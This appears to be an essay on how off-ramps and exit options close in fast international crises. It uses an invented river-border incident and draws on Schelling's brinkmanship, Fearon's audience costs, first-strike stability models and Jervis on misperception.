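# The loss of exit options in fast-moving crises

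## Crises, exits and decision cycles

An exit option, or off-ramp, is a move or settlement that lets a party to a crisis stop escalating on terms it prefers to fighting on. Governments sometimes reject one because they want the war. It is harder to explain a war that neither side wanted, where an exit existed for a while but disappeared before anyone with authority saw it and acted. One proposed explanation is that exits may disappear sooner as armed forces observe, decide and act faster, while the people who would use them still need about as long as ever to work out what the other side is offering.

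*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007) defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time in which to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Time pressure is therefore part of the definition. Because the definition also depends on perception, one government can be in a crisis while its opponent is not. The project's current dataset covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021 (Brecher, Wilkenfeld and colleagues 2025, *International Crisis Behavior Data Codebook, Version 16*). Using an earlier version that stopped at 1994, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld identified 109 "one-sided" crises, in which an adversary's words or actions put one state in a crisis, but the adversary did not think itself in one and so had no reason to look for an exit.

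Whether an act counts as escalation also depends on who is judging it. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by the American research institute RAND, defines escalation as a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A single bomb on a new kind of target may therefore count as escalation when more shooting of the same kind might not. The study distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a combatant acts on purpose without thinking the act escalatory, but the enemy sees it as such. Accidental escalation results from mistakes such as bombing the wrong target or straying over a boundary.

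A decision cycle is one round of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The best-known version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the expression "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, well before he drew the loop in the early 1990s. The idea was therefore about relative speed from the beginning. A side that completes its rounds faster than its opponent keeps the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. This is useful in a dogfight, but in a crisis one side may badly need the other to understand an offer, and an opponent who cannot keep up will struggle to do that.

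### A border incident

In this invented example, two countries, Arvia and Belden, share a river border. At 06:00, in fog, an Arvian patrol lands on Belden's bank by mistake. Belden's troops open fire, kill two of the soldiers and capture five. Belden's commander believes he has stopped a raid, while Arvia's general staff believes the patrol was ambushed. By 08:00, Arvia has moved artillery up to the river, and its president has promised on television to respond to the killings. The general staff schedules a bombardment of Belden's river posts for 20:00.

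At noon Belden pulls back its guns and sends an offer through a neutral embassy. Belden will return the prisoners and the dead, the two states will hold a joint inquiry, and neither will admit fault. Both governments prefer these terms to war, so the offer is an exit. At 17:00 the Arvian president and her ministers conclude that the offer is sincere. By 18:00 their order to cancel the bombardment has reached the batteries.

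The patrol's landing was accidental escalation. The artillery is harder to classify. If Arvia meant it as a precaution and Belden took it for preparation, it was inadvertent escalation. Belden's withdrawal of its guns was a conciliatory move, meant to show that it was willing to stop. Arvia took five hours after the offer arrived to conclude that it was real (its recognition time) and another hour to get an order to the gunners (its action delay). Closure is the point after which an exit no longer exists or is worse than fighting. Here it would have come at 20:00, two hours after the order reached the gunners, because Belden would not have handed anyone back after a bombardment.

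### Open, recognised, usable

Arvia's exit depended on three conditions holding at once: it was open, meaning that it existed on terms both sides would accept; Arvia's leaders recognised it; and it was usable, because they still had time to act. Changing one detail of the story at a time makes each condition fail on its own.

Suppose first that Belden has wanted the Arvian bank of the river for years and prefers a war to anything Arvia would concede. Arvia then has no exit, even if its leaders are perceptive and have a week to think. The Week's *The debate over Putin's 'off-ramps,' explained* describes a debate whose central question was whether Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was such a case. Anne Applebaum argued that people who proposed off-ramps for Vladimir Putin were wrong to assume he wanted to end the war, and she thought nobody could believe his promises. If she was right, a slower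 war would have had no more exits than a fast one. Timothy Snyder also doubted the need for an off-ramp, but his reason was that Putin controlled Russian television and could declare victory on it whenever he chose. On Snyder's account, stopping the war would already have done Putin little harm at home, so foreigners could do little to make it easier.

If Belden makes the same offer but Arvia's staff decide that the guns are moving to a better firing position and that the message is a stall, the deadline passes with acceptable terms on the president's desk. Something similar may have happened in the Kargil War of 1999, after Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. President Clinton persuaded Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw them. *We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises* (Williams and Adamopoulos, 2025) notes later reports suggesting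 that Sharif had not known how escalatory the crisis had become. If so, he could have withdrawn earlier but did not know enough about the danger to think it worthwhile. An American president's request may also have made withdrawal less damaging for him, so better information may not fully explain his decision.

In the last variant, the ministers accept the offer at 17:00, as in the original story, but the bombardment is due at 17:30 and the order to cancel it needs an hour to take effect. The guns fire even though everyone whose decision matters has understood the offer and wants to accept it. Washington and Moscow signed the Hotline Agreement in 1963 to reduce this danger, after diplomatic cables took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis.

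Exits are easily confused with other ways of stopping, and confusing them with surrender does the most damage. A party that surrenders has lost the means or the will to contest what is at stake, whereas when a party takes an exit, both it and its opponent could carry on. Politicians often blur the two because a leader who backs down from a public threat suffers politically at home, and rivals can exploit this by calling the exit a surrender. The confusion can also be dangerous abroad. Shlomo Ben-Ami, a former Israeli diplomat cited in The Week, warned that if Putin believed he had lost, he might regard using tactical nuclear weapons as the least he could do to save face.

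A ceasefire stops the shooting, but it may be a pause in which both armies reload rather than an exit from the crisis. It also can't serve as an exit from a crisis that has not yet turned violent. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May 2025. Pakistan's prime minister announced a victory, and an Indian naval officer said his side had met every misadventure with strength. Williams and Adamopoulos, in an essay published three days after the ceasefire, treat these claims as face-saving, which made it easier for each side to accept the ceasefire at home.

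A general peace settlement between two governments in dispute over a river would have to decide who owns it. Samuel Charap's 2022 outline for Ukraine was a settlement of this kind. Ukraine would be neutral and receive strong guarantees against another attack, while Russia would acquiesce in Ukraine's path to the European Union and accept that Ukraine had left its sphere of influence for good. Negotiators can spend years on such terms. An exit can leave the dispute unresolved, so the two governments might agree on one in an afternoon, but they may face another crisis over the river the following spring.

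### The word "off-ramp"

In American English, an off-ramp is a road for leaving a highway. Cold War strategists seldom if ever used the word. They usually pictured escalation as a ladder, most famously the 44-rung ladder of the deterrence theorist Herman Kahn, and Williams and Adamopoulos observe that most scholarship of the period treated escalation as linear and potentially automatic. In *Escalators and quagmires*, the British historian Lawrence Freedman (1991) offered a more hopeful image, an escalator, which runs down as well as up and has floors along the way where a rider can step off and consider where to go next.

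The term "off-ramp" gained currency in 2008, when Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called for a new model of deterrence in the opening piece of Joint Force Quarterly's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2008), an issue of the American military's professional journal. He wrote that American forces should be able to raise and lower tension in proportion, and to change course when deterrence was about to fail. "These on-ramps and off-ramps", in his view, gave "a vital measure of control in conflict" and a chance for both sides to solve problems more carefully. In Mullen's model, the United States builds both kinds of ramp to make its threats more credible.

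By 2022, "off-ramp" had shifted from meaning a feature of one's own military planning to meaning something offered to the enemy. In *Vladimir Putin's off-ramp* (2022), written two weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the columnist Martin Schram complained about clichés and wrote that everyone understood the phrase to mean a face-saving offer that Putin could accept. The Star Tribune's *Fig leafs and off-ramps* (2022) reports that President Biden wondered aloud at a fundraiser that October what Putin's off-ramp was. Only in this later sense can people object that an enemy does not deserve an off-ramp.

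Williams and Adamopoulos, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, define off-ramps as ways for both sides to back away from escalation while saving face, and they distinguish three types:

- **Communication.** Leaders exchange messages, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did by letter in 1962. The assumption is that escalation came about by accident or inadvertently, and that the leaders need a moment to see the other side's view.
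- **Third parties.** An outsider pushes the antagonists off their course, as Clinton did in 1999.
- **Narrative manipulation.** Each side tells a story in which it can stop. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and five days later Iran attacked an American base in Iraq. Iran's supreme leader then posted a doctored photograph of a slapped Donald Trump, Trump announced that all was well, and neither went further. (Iran had also shot down a Ukrainian passenger jet by mistake, which probably helped to cool things.)

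Letters and hotlines, face-saving stories, and mediators help in different ways. A letter is rarely an exit in itself, but it helps a government recognise one, and a fast channel helps keep that exit usable. A face-saving story makes it easier for a government to stop, which can create an exit where there was none. A good mediator may do any of these things. The difference matters because a hotline does little for a president constrained by her own voters, and Williams and Adamopoulos suspect that domestic politics is often the larger obstacle. They also think an off-ramp's most important role today may be to provide a pause, given how fast conflicts and the stories about them now move. Their policy commentary illustrates these types mainly with crises that ended well, so it cannot show how often off-ramps fail or whether speed causes the failures.

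### The argument in four premises

The claim that speed costs governments their exits is a chain of four premises.

1. The parties avoid an unwanted war only if some exit is open, recognised and usable.
2. Exits close as a crisis proceeds.
3. Faster decision cycles bring closure forward by more than they speed up human recognition and action.
4. The people who would have used an exit often do not observe its closure.

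In the river example, suppose that better sensors and quicker planning let Arvia bring its bombardment forward from 20:00 to 15:00. They also help the ministers accept Belden's noon offer in four hours instead of five, and cut the action delay from sixty minutes to thirty. Arvia is now faster at everything, but its order to cancel reaches the batteries at 16:30, an hour and a half too late. If nobody has told the ministers that the guns have fired, they spend the last hour of their meeting debating an exit that no longer exists, which is a case of unnoticed closure. If the technology had cut recognition time to two hours, the order would have arrived at 14:30 and the exit would have survived. The effect of faster crises on exits therefore depends on how much each part of the process speeds up.

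Nobody developed the premises as a set. The first premise is nearly true by definition if "unwanted" means that both sides would have given something up to avoid the war, and it doesn't cover deliberate wars. Bargaining theorists study how public threats close exits by making it harder to back down, while scholars of military planning study how plans close them by rewarding whoever moves first.

The premise about speed combines military writing on tempo with the psychology of reading an enemy's intentions, two fields with little contact. A RAND study supports the military half: technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster. The study also found that Chinese and American doctrine both emphasised surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither appeared to take into account how an adversary would react to them in a limited war.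 These findings concern the tempo of forces, which is not evidence of how quickly leaders recognise an offer.

The evidence that exits can close unnoticed comes mostly from historians. RAND's study makes a related point, that escalation can proceed in steps so small that even the side taking them may not recognise it until afterwards. American submarines, for example, went from barely affecting Japan's merchant shipping to destroying its economy without any single action that changed the terms of the war. The study followed a 2004 Air Force war game in which escalation got out of control, surprising both the players and the people running it. But a side can pass a threshold without losing an exit, and many conflicts escalate and then stop.

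Because the premises come from different sources, evidence for one adds little support for the others, and the doubts about each add up. Someone who is certain of the first premise and gives each of the other three an 80 percent chance, treating them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at about 51 percent.

The historical record also gives grounds for caution. Scholars of unintended war disagree about the mechanism. Some blame technical failures, some a military momentum that leaders cannot halt, and some the misreading of a limited strike as a threat to the state's existence. According to *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), truly inadvertent wars are rare whatever the mechanism, and rivals in an escalating crisis often find a way out. For instance, Washington and Tehran did not go to war when an Iranian-backed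 drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024. *Back to the Brink*, an older study from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, counts over 450 international crises since the First World War, 45 percent of which involved no violence. It does not show how many of the violent crises were unintended.

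## Backing down as a move in the game

Two governments that both prefer peace may still fight if each thinks the other is about to attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 RAND paper reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked whether this could happen between opponents who think clearly and understand their predicament. The paper opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to.

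Schelling gave each player a choice between attacking and holding back. Both score 1 if they both hold back and 0 if they both attack. If only one attacks, he scores 0.5 and the other scores −0.5. Each player therefore does best when both hold back, but if the other attacks, he does better by attacking too. Schelling then supposed that each player has some chance, known to both, of attacking without good reason, perhaps because he is irrational or because someone launches the attack by mistake.

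Call the opponent's chance of doing this p. A player who attacks can expect 0.5(1 − p), and one who holds back can expect (1 − p) − 0.5p, so holding back is better as long as p is below 0.5. If p is below 0.5 for both players, both know it, and each has only the other's irrationality or an accident to fear. If p is above 0.5 for one of them, his opponent will attack in self-defence, and he will expect this and attack too. Small fears therefore don't multiply into large ones in this game, contrary to the intuition Schelling had set out to examine. The chance of war either stays at the level set by irrationality and accident or jumps to certainty.

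When people act on nerves, though, the danger can build in stages. Fright may make the burglar more likely to shoot, and the householder may see this and become more frightened himself. Schelling regarded this mutual fright as more physiology than reasoning, but it may well be more common in a crisis that leaves leaders little time to calculate.

He also found that a player can gain by weakening his own ability to surprise the other player. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

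In Schelling's game, each player can only attack or hold back. The burglar in his example, who meets an armed homeowner, would prefer to leave the way he came in, but the game doesn't include that choice, and neither player can get out of danger on his own.

### Adding an exit

Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side feels driven to attack by fear that the other is about to. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) assessed American and Soviet nuclear forces by comparing the losses from striking first with the losses from waiting and risking an enemy strike. Suppose, for illustration, that a government loses 100 if the enemy strikes first, 80 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if it waits and no attack comes. If the chance of an enemy attack is p, the expected loss from waiting is 100p, so striking first is the better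 choice once p passes 0.8. A government that is 90 percent sure of an attack and has only those two choices would therefore be right to strike first, even though it expects the war to be a disaster.

Now suppose the government can back down, at a loss of 20, and that an enemy who gets his way always leaves it alone. The government should wait while p is below 0.2 and back down when p is higher. It should never strike, however sure it is that an attack is coming, because a loss of 20 is better than a loss of 80. Striking first is still 20 better than letting the enemy do so, but that is no longer a reason to start a war.

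It is generous to assume that backing down is perfectly safe. Schelling observed that governments may refuse to back down if it would leave them militarily vulnerable even for a moment. Troops travelling home, for example, are poorly placed to fight. Let q be the chance that the enemy attacks anyway after the government backs down, in which case the government loses 100 as before. The average loss from backing down is then 20(1 − q) + 100q, or 20 + 80q, which is less than the loss of 80 from striking first as long as q is below 0.75. (If the government loses the 20 on top of the 100, the limit falls to 0.6.) Backing down can therefore be quite unsafe and still be better than striking first, but it also has to be better than waiting. If it only cuts the chance of attack from 50 percent to 40, the average loss is 52, compared with 50 for waiting.

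First-strike advantage still matters when the exit is unsafe. If new weapons reduced the loss from striking first to 40, a government without an exit would strike once p passed 0.4, and a government with an exit would take it only if q was below 0.25. Weapons that reward surprise therefore make a government less willing to accept a risky exit. The loss from backing down matters too. If backing down meant a loss of 85, the government would prefer to strike even if it were certain that the enemy would leave it alone, so the exit would be closed by the definition used earlier.

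*Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) identifies four more general conditions that together make the probability of a general nuclear exchange zero, even when striking first keeps a significant advantage. They rule out the usual worry that a government certain of terrible retaliation might still strike first, as the least of evils, if it thought war likely enough. Powell concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, since stability depends on how several factors interact. His conditions are sufficient for stability, so a crisis that fails to meet one of them may still be stable.

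Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter first printed in his 1990 book on nuclear deterrence, relaxes his earlier assumption that there are only two nuclear superpowers. He shows that a crisis among M superpowers is completely stable if the level of certainty that would justify a first strike is higher than (M − 1)/M, which is two-thirds for three powers and nine-tenths for ten. A threshold of 0.8, as in the example without an exit, would be high enough for four powers but not for five, which would require more than 0.8.

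Results like these are reassuring about war, but they also make threats less credible. If neither side would ever choose to attack, neither has much reason to believe the other's threat to do so. An easy exit also invites pressure. The government in the example will concede as soon as it puts the chance of attack above 20 percent, so an opponent who knows this has a reason to look dangerous. The government might do better in the bargaining if it could not back down at all.

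### Burning the bridge

Schelling had a homely example of this. A man wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. A price of $17,000 would now really cost him $22,000, so he would sooner walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. By making it expensive to give way, the buyer has avoided having to. (The seller's best reply is to find the third party and pay him to cancel the bet.)

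An army can commit itself to fighting by burning the bridge behind it. An enemy who expects the army to run may keep advancing, but if it has no way to retreat, he has to decide whether he wants the battle. Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, describes how Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to fight if the Communists attacked, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Schelling thought this was a shrewd move. He noted that the Pentagon liked to have plenty of options, but he argued that some options are an embarrassment. In his view, when deterrence fails, it is usually because the enemy thought he saw an option that the American government had failed to get rid of.

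He explained the tactic with a legal doctrine called the last clear chance. Before a road accident, either driver can at first prevent it, and by the end neither can. In between, there is often a period when only one of them can still stop or turn aside, and the law holds that driver responsible. In a confrontation that both sides want to survive, the advantage often goes to the side that can no longer stop, because it has closed its own exit early and left its opponent's open. The Greek commander Xenophon did both. To deter an attack, he placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine, and when he had to charge a hill, he left its defenders a way to escape.

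The tactic works only if the opponent still has an exit and knows that he is the only one who does. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter, each bound by his offer as soon as he signs it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, both have lost their exits and are committed to incompatible positions, but neither knows it until a letter arrives. Faster post would help, but if the bargainers also sign sooner, the first letter must still arrive before the second person signs. Two presidents who each make a binding threat within an hour of an incident, and whose messages take two hours to arrive, are worse off than two who wait a day and use the same channel.

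Leaders sometimes close options with words alone. In his speech of 22 October 1962, which opened the public phase of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy said the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". This was hard to reconcile with his administration's policy of responding in proportion to the provocation. Schelling wasn't sure whether Kennedy meant it, but thought saying it must have made full-scale war somewhat more likely if a single missile had gone off, because officials would have read the sentence as policy.

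Once a threat has failed, the commitment behind it helps neither side. Both would like to undo it, but they disagree about how, since each way leads to a different settlement, and they may be unable to cooperate. Schelling's advice was to help the opponent out of his commitment, for example by arguing that he was never really committed or that a moderate concession is consistent with what he said before. He also advised against gaining too much from the concession, because the opponent then won't make it. This is much the same idea as the face-saving stories that Williams and Adamopoulos count among their off-ramps.

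### Leaving something to chance

Burning a bridge is persuasive when a sane government might accept the fight that follows. It is hard to do the same with nuclear war, because nobody will believe that a president would deliberately start one over road access to Berlin, and it is difficult to arrange things so that he would have to. Schelling's solution was a threat "that leaves something to chance", in which a government raises the risk of a war that neither side wants and neither can be sure of preventing. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, he won't be believed. Rocking the boat gives the companion a reason to row, because it might capsize even if neither man wants it to.

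In this account, the brink of war is a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, and nobody on it knows exactly how great the risk is. A cliff edge would be less useful, because a person can stand there safely and decide whether to jump. Brinkmanship means going far enough down the slope that you may fall despite your best efforts and drag your opponent with you.

Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known probability each time of setting off total war. Only the Russians' compliance with a demand can stop it. A small probability works better here than a large one. With an ordinary deterrent threat, a government loses nothing by threatening too much if the threat succeeds, because it never has to act. But the box is dangerous from the first day, and an enemy who decides to comply still needs time to do so. If he needs ten days,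 the chance of war before he finishes is about 10 percent at a daily risk of 1 percent, and about 65 percent at a daily risk of 10 percent. At the higher risk, he may reasonably wonder whether complying is worth the trouble.

The danger therefore depends on how long the enemy takes to comply. He can back down throughout, but each day he spends recognising that option and carrying out the decision adds another chance of disaster, and more such chances per day would also raise his risk. Schelling said that such a threat makes sense only if the other side can comply quickly enough to keep the total risk tolerable.

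He thought governments could create this sort of risk without a box, because their decision-making was imperfect. A decision taken quickly in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room or whether the staff have finished a particular study. An official acting on delegated authority may choose differently than the cabinet would have.

Peter Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (International Organization, 2025) builds a formal model on the same idea. A defender decides how strongly to arm, and a challenger then decides whether to challenge. If challenged, the defender either gives way or fights. A war can end in a conventional victory for either side or by turning nuclear through accident or inadvertent escalation. Each kind of ending has a hazard rate, meaning the chance that it happens in the next unit of time if the war is still going on. The nuclear rate is a constant,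 n. The conventional rate is α/(p(1 − p)), where p is here the defender's chance of winning a conventional war and α sets how quickly such wars end. The more evenly matched the two sides are, the longer a war tends to last.

When n and α are both 1 and the sides are evenly matched, the conventional rate is 4 and the nuclear rate is 1, so one war in five ends in a nuclear exchange. If one side instead has a 90 percent chance of winning, the conventional rate rises to about 11, and about one war in twelve turns nuclear. Nuclear powers therefore have a reason to make their wars quick and decisive. Schram thinks this helps to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956 instead of acting with restraint, and why India acted decisively in Kashmir in 2019.

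A shorter war gives fewer chances for nuclear escalation, which is a serious argument for speed. But in Schram's model neither side can act once the fighting starts, so they can back down only beforehand, and shortening the war can't remove any opportunity to settle. The rate of nuclear escalation also stays the same however quickly leaders decide. Schram leaves to future research the possibility that rapid decisions raise it. If halving the length of a war doubled the nuclear risk per day, most of the benefit would disappear.

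His model also shows that the defender's option to back down can encourage the challenger. A higher risk of nuclear escalation makes war worse for both sides, which should discourage the challenger. But it also makes the defender more willing to back down, and a challenger who understands this may go ahead. In some cases the defender then needs a larger conventional army than it would in a world without nuclear weapons, just to make fighting more attractive than backing down.

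### Fearon's horizon

In the examples so far, a government loses the same amount whenever it backs down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) instead assumes that the loss grows as a public confrontation goes on. A leader who backs down loses what he concedes, which is the same early or late. He also incurs an audience cost, the political damage at home from having escalated in public and then retreated. Each public demand or show of force makes a later retreat more embarrassing.

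*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) models a crisis as a game between two states in dispute over a prize. At every moment, each state can attack, back down or escalate, and escalating means only staying in the crisis. A state that backs down gives the other the prize and incurs its audience cost, which starts at zero and rises at a steady rate. If either attacks, both get their payoff from war, which is worse than never having had a dispute. Each state knows its own cost of war but not its opponent's.

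Suppose that a government would lose 20 by going to war, and that each public step adds 2 to its audience cost, which is what it would lose by backing down. After three steps it would lose 6 by backing down, which is unpleasant but much better than war. After nine steps it would lose 18. At the tenth step, its horizon, the two losses are equal, and from then on the government would rather fight than back down. The value of the prize and the loss from war have not changed, but the leader's public statements have made backing down worse, so he now prefers a war he would once have given up the prize to avoid. Political scientists call this lock-in.

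If both sides knew everything, they would have no crisis. Suppose the opponent's audience cost rises by only 1 per step, so that its horizon is at twenty steps. It can work out that after the tenth step the first government will fight rather than retreat. The opponent would then back down, because it would lose 10 by backing down and 20 by going to war. Since it can foresee this, it backs down at the start, when it loses nothing by doing so.

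Both governments keep escalating because neither knows how much the other fears war, and one more step may make the opponent give up. The governments that fear war most tend to drop out early, so one that is still making threats at the eighth step is probably more willing to fight than its opponent would have guessed at the first. Usually one side learns enough to back down in time. But if neither learns enough before both reach the point where they prefer war to backing down, they go to war.

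Fearon concluded that once a crisis has begun, the publicly known balance of military power has no direct effect on who backs down, because both governments already took it into account when they decided to enter. In his model, relative audience costs determine who backs down, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to do so. He therefore expected democracies to do well. Because higher audience costs in the model improve a state's prospects at the outset, leaders should want to be able to lock themselves in.

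Özyurt disagrees about that last point. He changes one feature of the game by assuming that some governments will never back down, for reasons unrelated to the cost of war, and that flexible governments can imitate them. In his version, the flexible governments become less likely to back down as the crisis continues. With a prize worth 20 and an opponent whose audience cost rises by 2 per step, the rate at which a government backs down falls from 10 percent per step at the start to 5 percent by the tenth.

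He also finds that fast-rising audience costs can hurt the state that has them. A flexible opponent backs down at a higher rate against such a state, so an opponent that stays in quickly gains a reputation for being stubborn. This can outweigh the benefit of the commitment if the prize is small relative to the cost of war, or if each side already thought the other was likely to be stubborn.

In Fearon's model, time represents the amount of escalation, so the horizon in the example is ten public steps, whether they take ten days or one. At one step a day, an offer that arrives just after the eighth step leaves two days to accept it. If the governments take all ten steps in twenty-four hours, the same offer leaves less than five hours. In the river example, Arvia's ministers needed five hours to believe Belden's offer and another hour to get an order to the guns. They would have had time in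 the slow crisis but not in the fast one, even though the threats and the offer were the same.

That conclusion assumes that each step adds as much audience cost in a fast crisis as in a slow one, which may not be true. Voters can punish a leader only for abandoning positions they have heard about, and by the evening news they may not have noticed four of the day's ten steps. Özyurt suggests that audience costs rise partly because a leader who sticks to a hard line gradually convinces people of his resolve, and so has more to lose by abandoning it. If that takes days, a one-day crisis will not produce ten days' worth of audience cost. In the example, if each step added 1 instead of 2, the horizon would move out to twenty steps. A government taking ten steps a day would then have two days to get out instead of one, which is still much less than the ten days it had in the slower crisis.

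### Do leaders lock themselves in?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for evidence of Fearon's mechanism and found hardly any. They picked cases that should have supported it, such as those in which a democracy gave an authoritarian state a clear ultimatum and backed it with a show of force. They found no clear case in which a public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished him for not following through, which would have been the most convincing evidence.

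Leaders dislike giving up the option to back down. A 1977 study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing looked at threats in twentieth-century crises and found none that created a commitment the government did not already have. Governments usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences" and left the time, place and nature of their response vague. When they did issue a plain ultimatum, it was almost always because they had already decided to fight. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard think this is sensible, because a leader in a crisis is also trying to find out what the other side will accept, and committing himself before he knows would cause many unnecessary wars.

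Leaders who need to retreat have plenty of excuses. They can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that he has made up for it with a concession elsewhere. They can defer to a neutral party. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. Snyder and Borghard cite experiments in which Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave Americans hypothetical crises where a president made a threat and did not follow through. The penalty for backing down shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information.

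Other survey experiments, by Michael Tomz, found large audience costs even after accounting for respondents' views of the policy. His respondents complained about the leader's inconsistency and damaged credibility, as Fearon would expect. Snyder and Borghard object that a survey tells respondents directly about the broken threat, which real news coverage may not do. That objection seems fair, though it also means that audience costs could be larger in a crisis that the press covers closely.

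The historical cases are mixed. Snyder and Borghard treat the Suez crisis of 1956 as the clearest example of a democratic ultimatum. The threat failed and Britain backed down, but they judge that the British public did not punish its leader for it. In the Iran hostage crisis the American public did punish the president, but Snyder and Borghard give this mechanism only a secondary role in the few crises where they find it, and in those the public was already hawkish before any threat. They make a similar point about Britain's confrontation with France in 1898 over Fashoda, on the Nile. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, had been inclined to be flexible, but the public and part of his cabinet demanded a hard line. He then published his uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which appeared to make it harder for him to back down.

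Defenders of the theory reply that if audience costs are large, sensible leaders will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians will rarely see a leader incur those costs. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) notes that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. It tries to get round the problem by modelling how countries escalate and back down, then estimating the audience costs that would best explain their recorded behaviour.

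The data cover militarised disputes from 1993 to 2007. In each month of the model, two countries each choose between peaceful behaviour, crisis-level behaviour such as a threat, and war. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent carries on. The researchers estimated this cost separately for each country, without assuming that democracies have higher ones, and then calculated what would happen if it rose. They did this for directed pairs of countries, counting the effect of A's audience cost on its relations with B separately from the effect of B's on its relations with A.

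Higher audience costs made a country stand firm more often in 78 percent of directed pairs and made its opponent back down more often in 75 percent, as Schelling and Fearon would predict. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also found that a country with higher costs starts more disputes in 81 percent of pairs, presumably because it expects to do better in them. Even so, in two-thirds of directed pairs, higher costs for one country made disputes less common in the long run, because other countries became more reluctant to start disputes with it. When both countries' costs rose equally, peace became more likely in 80 percent of pairs.

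These results contradict Snyder and Borghard less than they seem to. Snyder and Borghard ask whether the public punishes a leader for the gap between his words and his actions, and they accept that people care about national honour whether or not he has made a threat. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco count any penalty for backing down before the opponent does, whatever the reason for it. Leaders could therefore be punished heavily for retreating even if the public cares very little that they bluffed. The estimates also depend on the model used to produce them, a weakness that historical research based on cabinet minutes doesn't have.

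For a leader looking for a way out, whether the penalty for backing down grows during the crisis matters much more than the reason for the penalty. A public that cares about honour from the first day punishes retreat heavily, but a constant penalty does not produce a horizon. If a leader would lose 15 by backing down and 20 by going to war throughout the crisis, backing down is as good an option on the tenth day as on the first. Snyder and Borghard's evidence suggests that leaders can often keep the penalty from growing by being vague and then making excuses. This probably works less well in a very fast crisis, since a good excuse may need new information, a willing mediator or some help from the opponent, all of which take time to arrange.

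Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco can't settle the question either, because they hold each country's audience cost fixed throughout a dispute to keep the estimation manageable. Their data also record decisions by month, so a crisis in which two governments made ten threats and stood down within a week could fit inside a single entry.

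## Recognising a conciliatory move

When Belden pulled back its guns at noon in the river example, Arvia's ministers could have explained it in three ways. Belden might want to stop. It might be moving the guns to a better position and using its offer to gain time. Or it might be running out of shells, in which case some of the ministers would want to press on and demand more than the prisoners. The three look much the same from across the river, so sensible people can miss an open exit.

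### Seeing what one expects

The American political scientist Robert Jervis proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers fit new information into the beliefs they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous or they are confident in the belief. He developed the article's ideas in a book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the article, Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the suit colours reversed. People took longer to identify a red spade than an ordinary card, and sometimes mistook it for an ordinary card at first. Once they had identified one reversed card correctly, they recognised others much faster. If governments behave similarly, the first sincere offer from an old enemy should take the longest to recognise.

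Jervis didn't think it was necessarily irrational to fit new evidence to an existing belief. A scientist who gave up a good theory at every odd reading would make no progress, and a government also has to allow for deception. He also didn't think that people who judge an enemy correctly are more open-minded than others. Churchill and Chamberlain both interpreted ambiguous Nazi actions to fit their own views of Hitler, and Churchill's view happened to be right. Suspicious people can also be wrong. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen thought Bismarck had aggressive plans, although his main goal by then was to protect the status quo. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked rather like his earlier ones to prepare for war.

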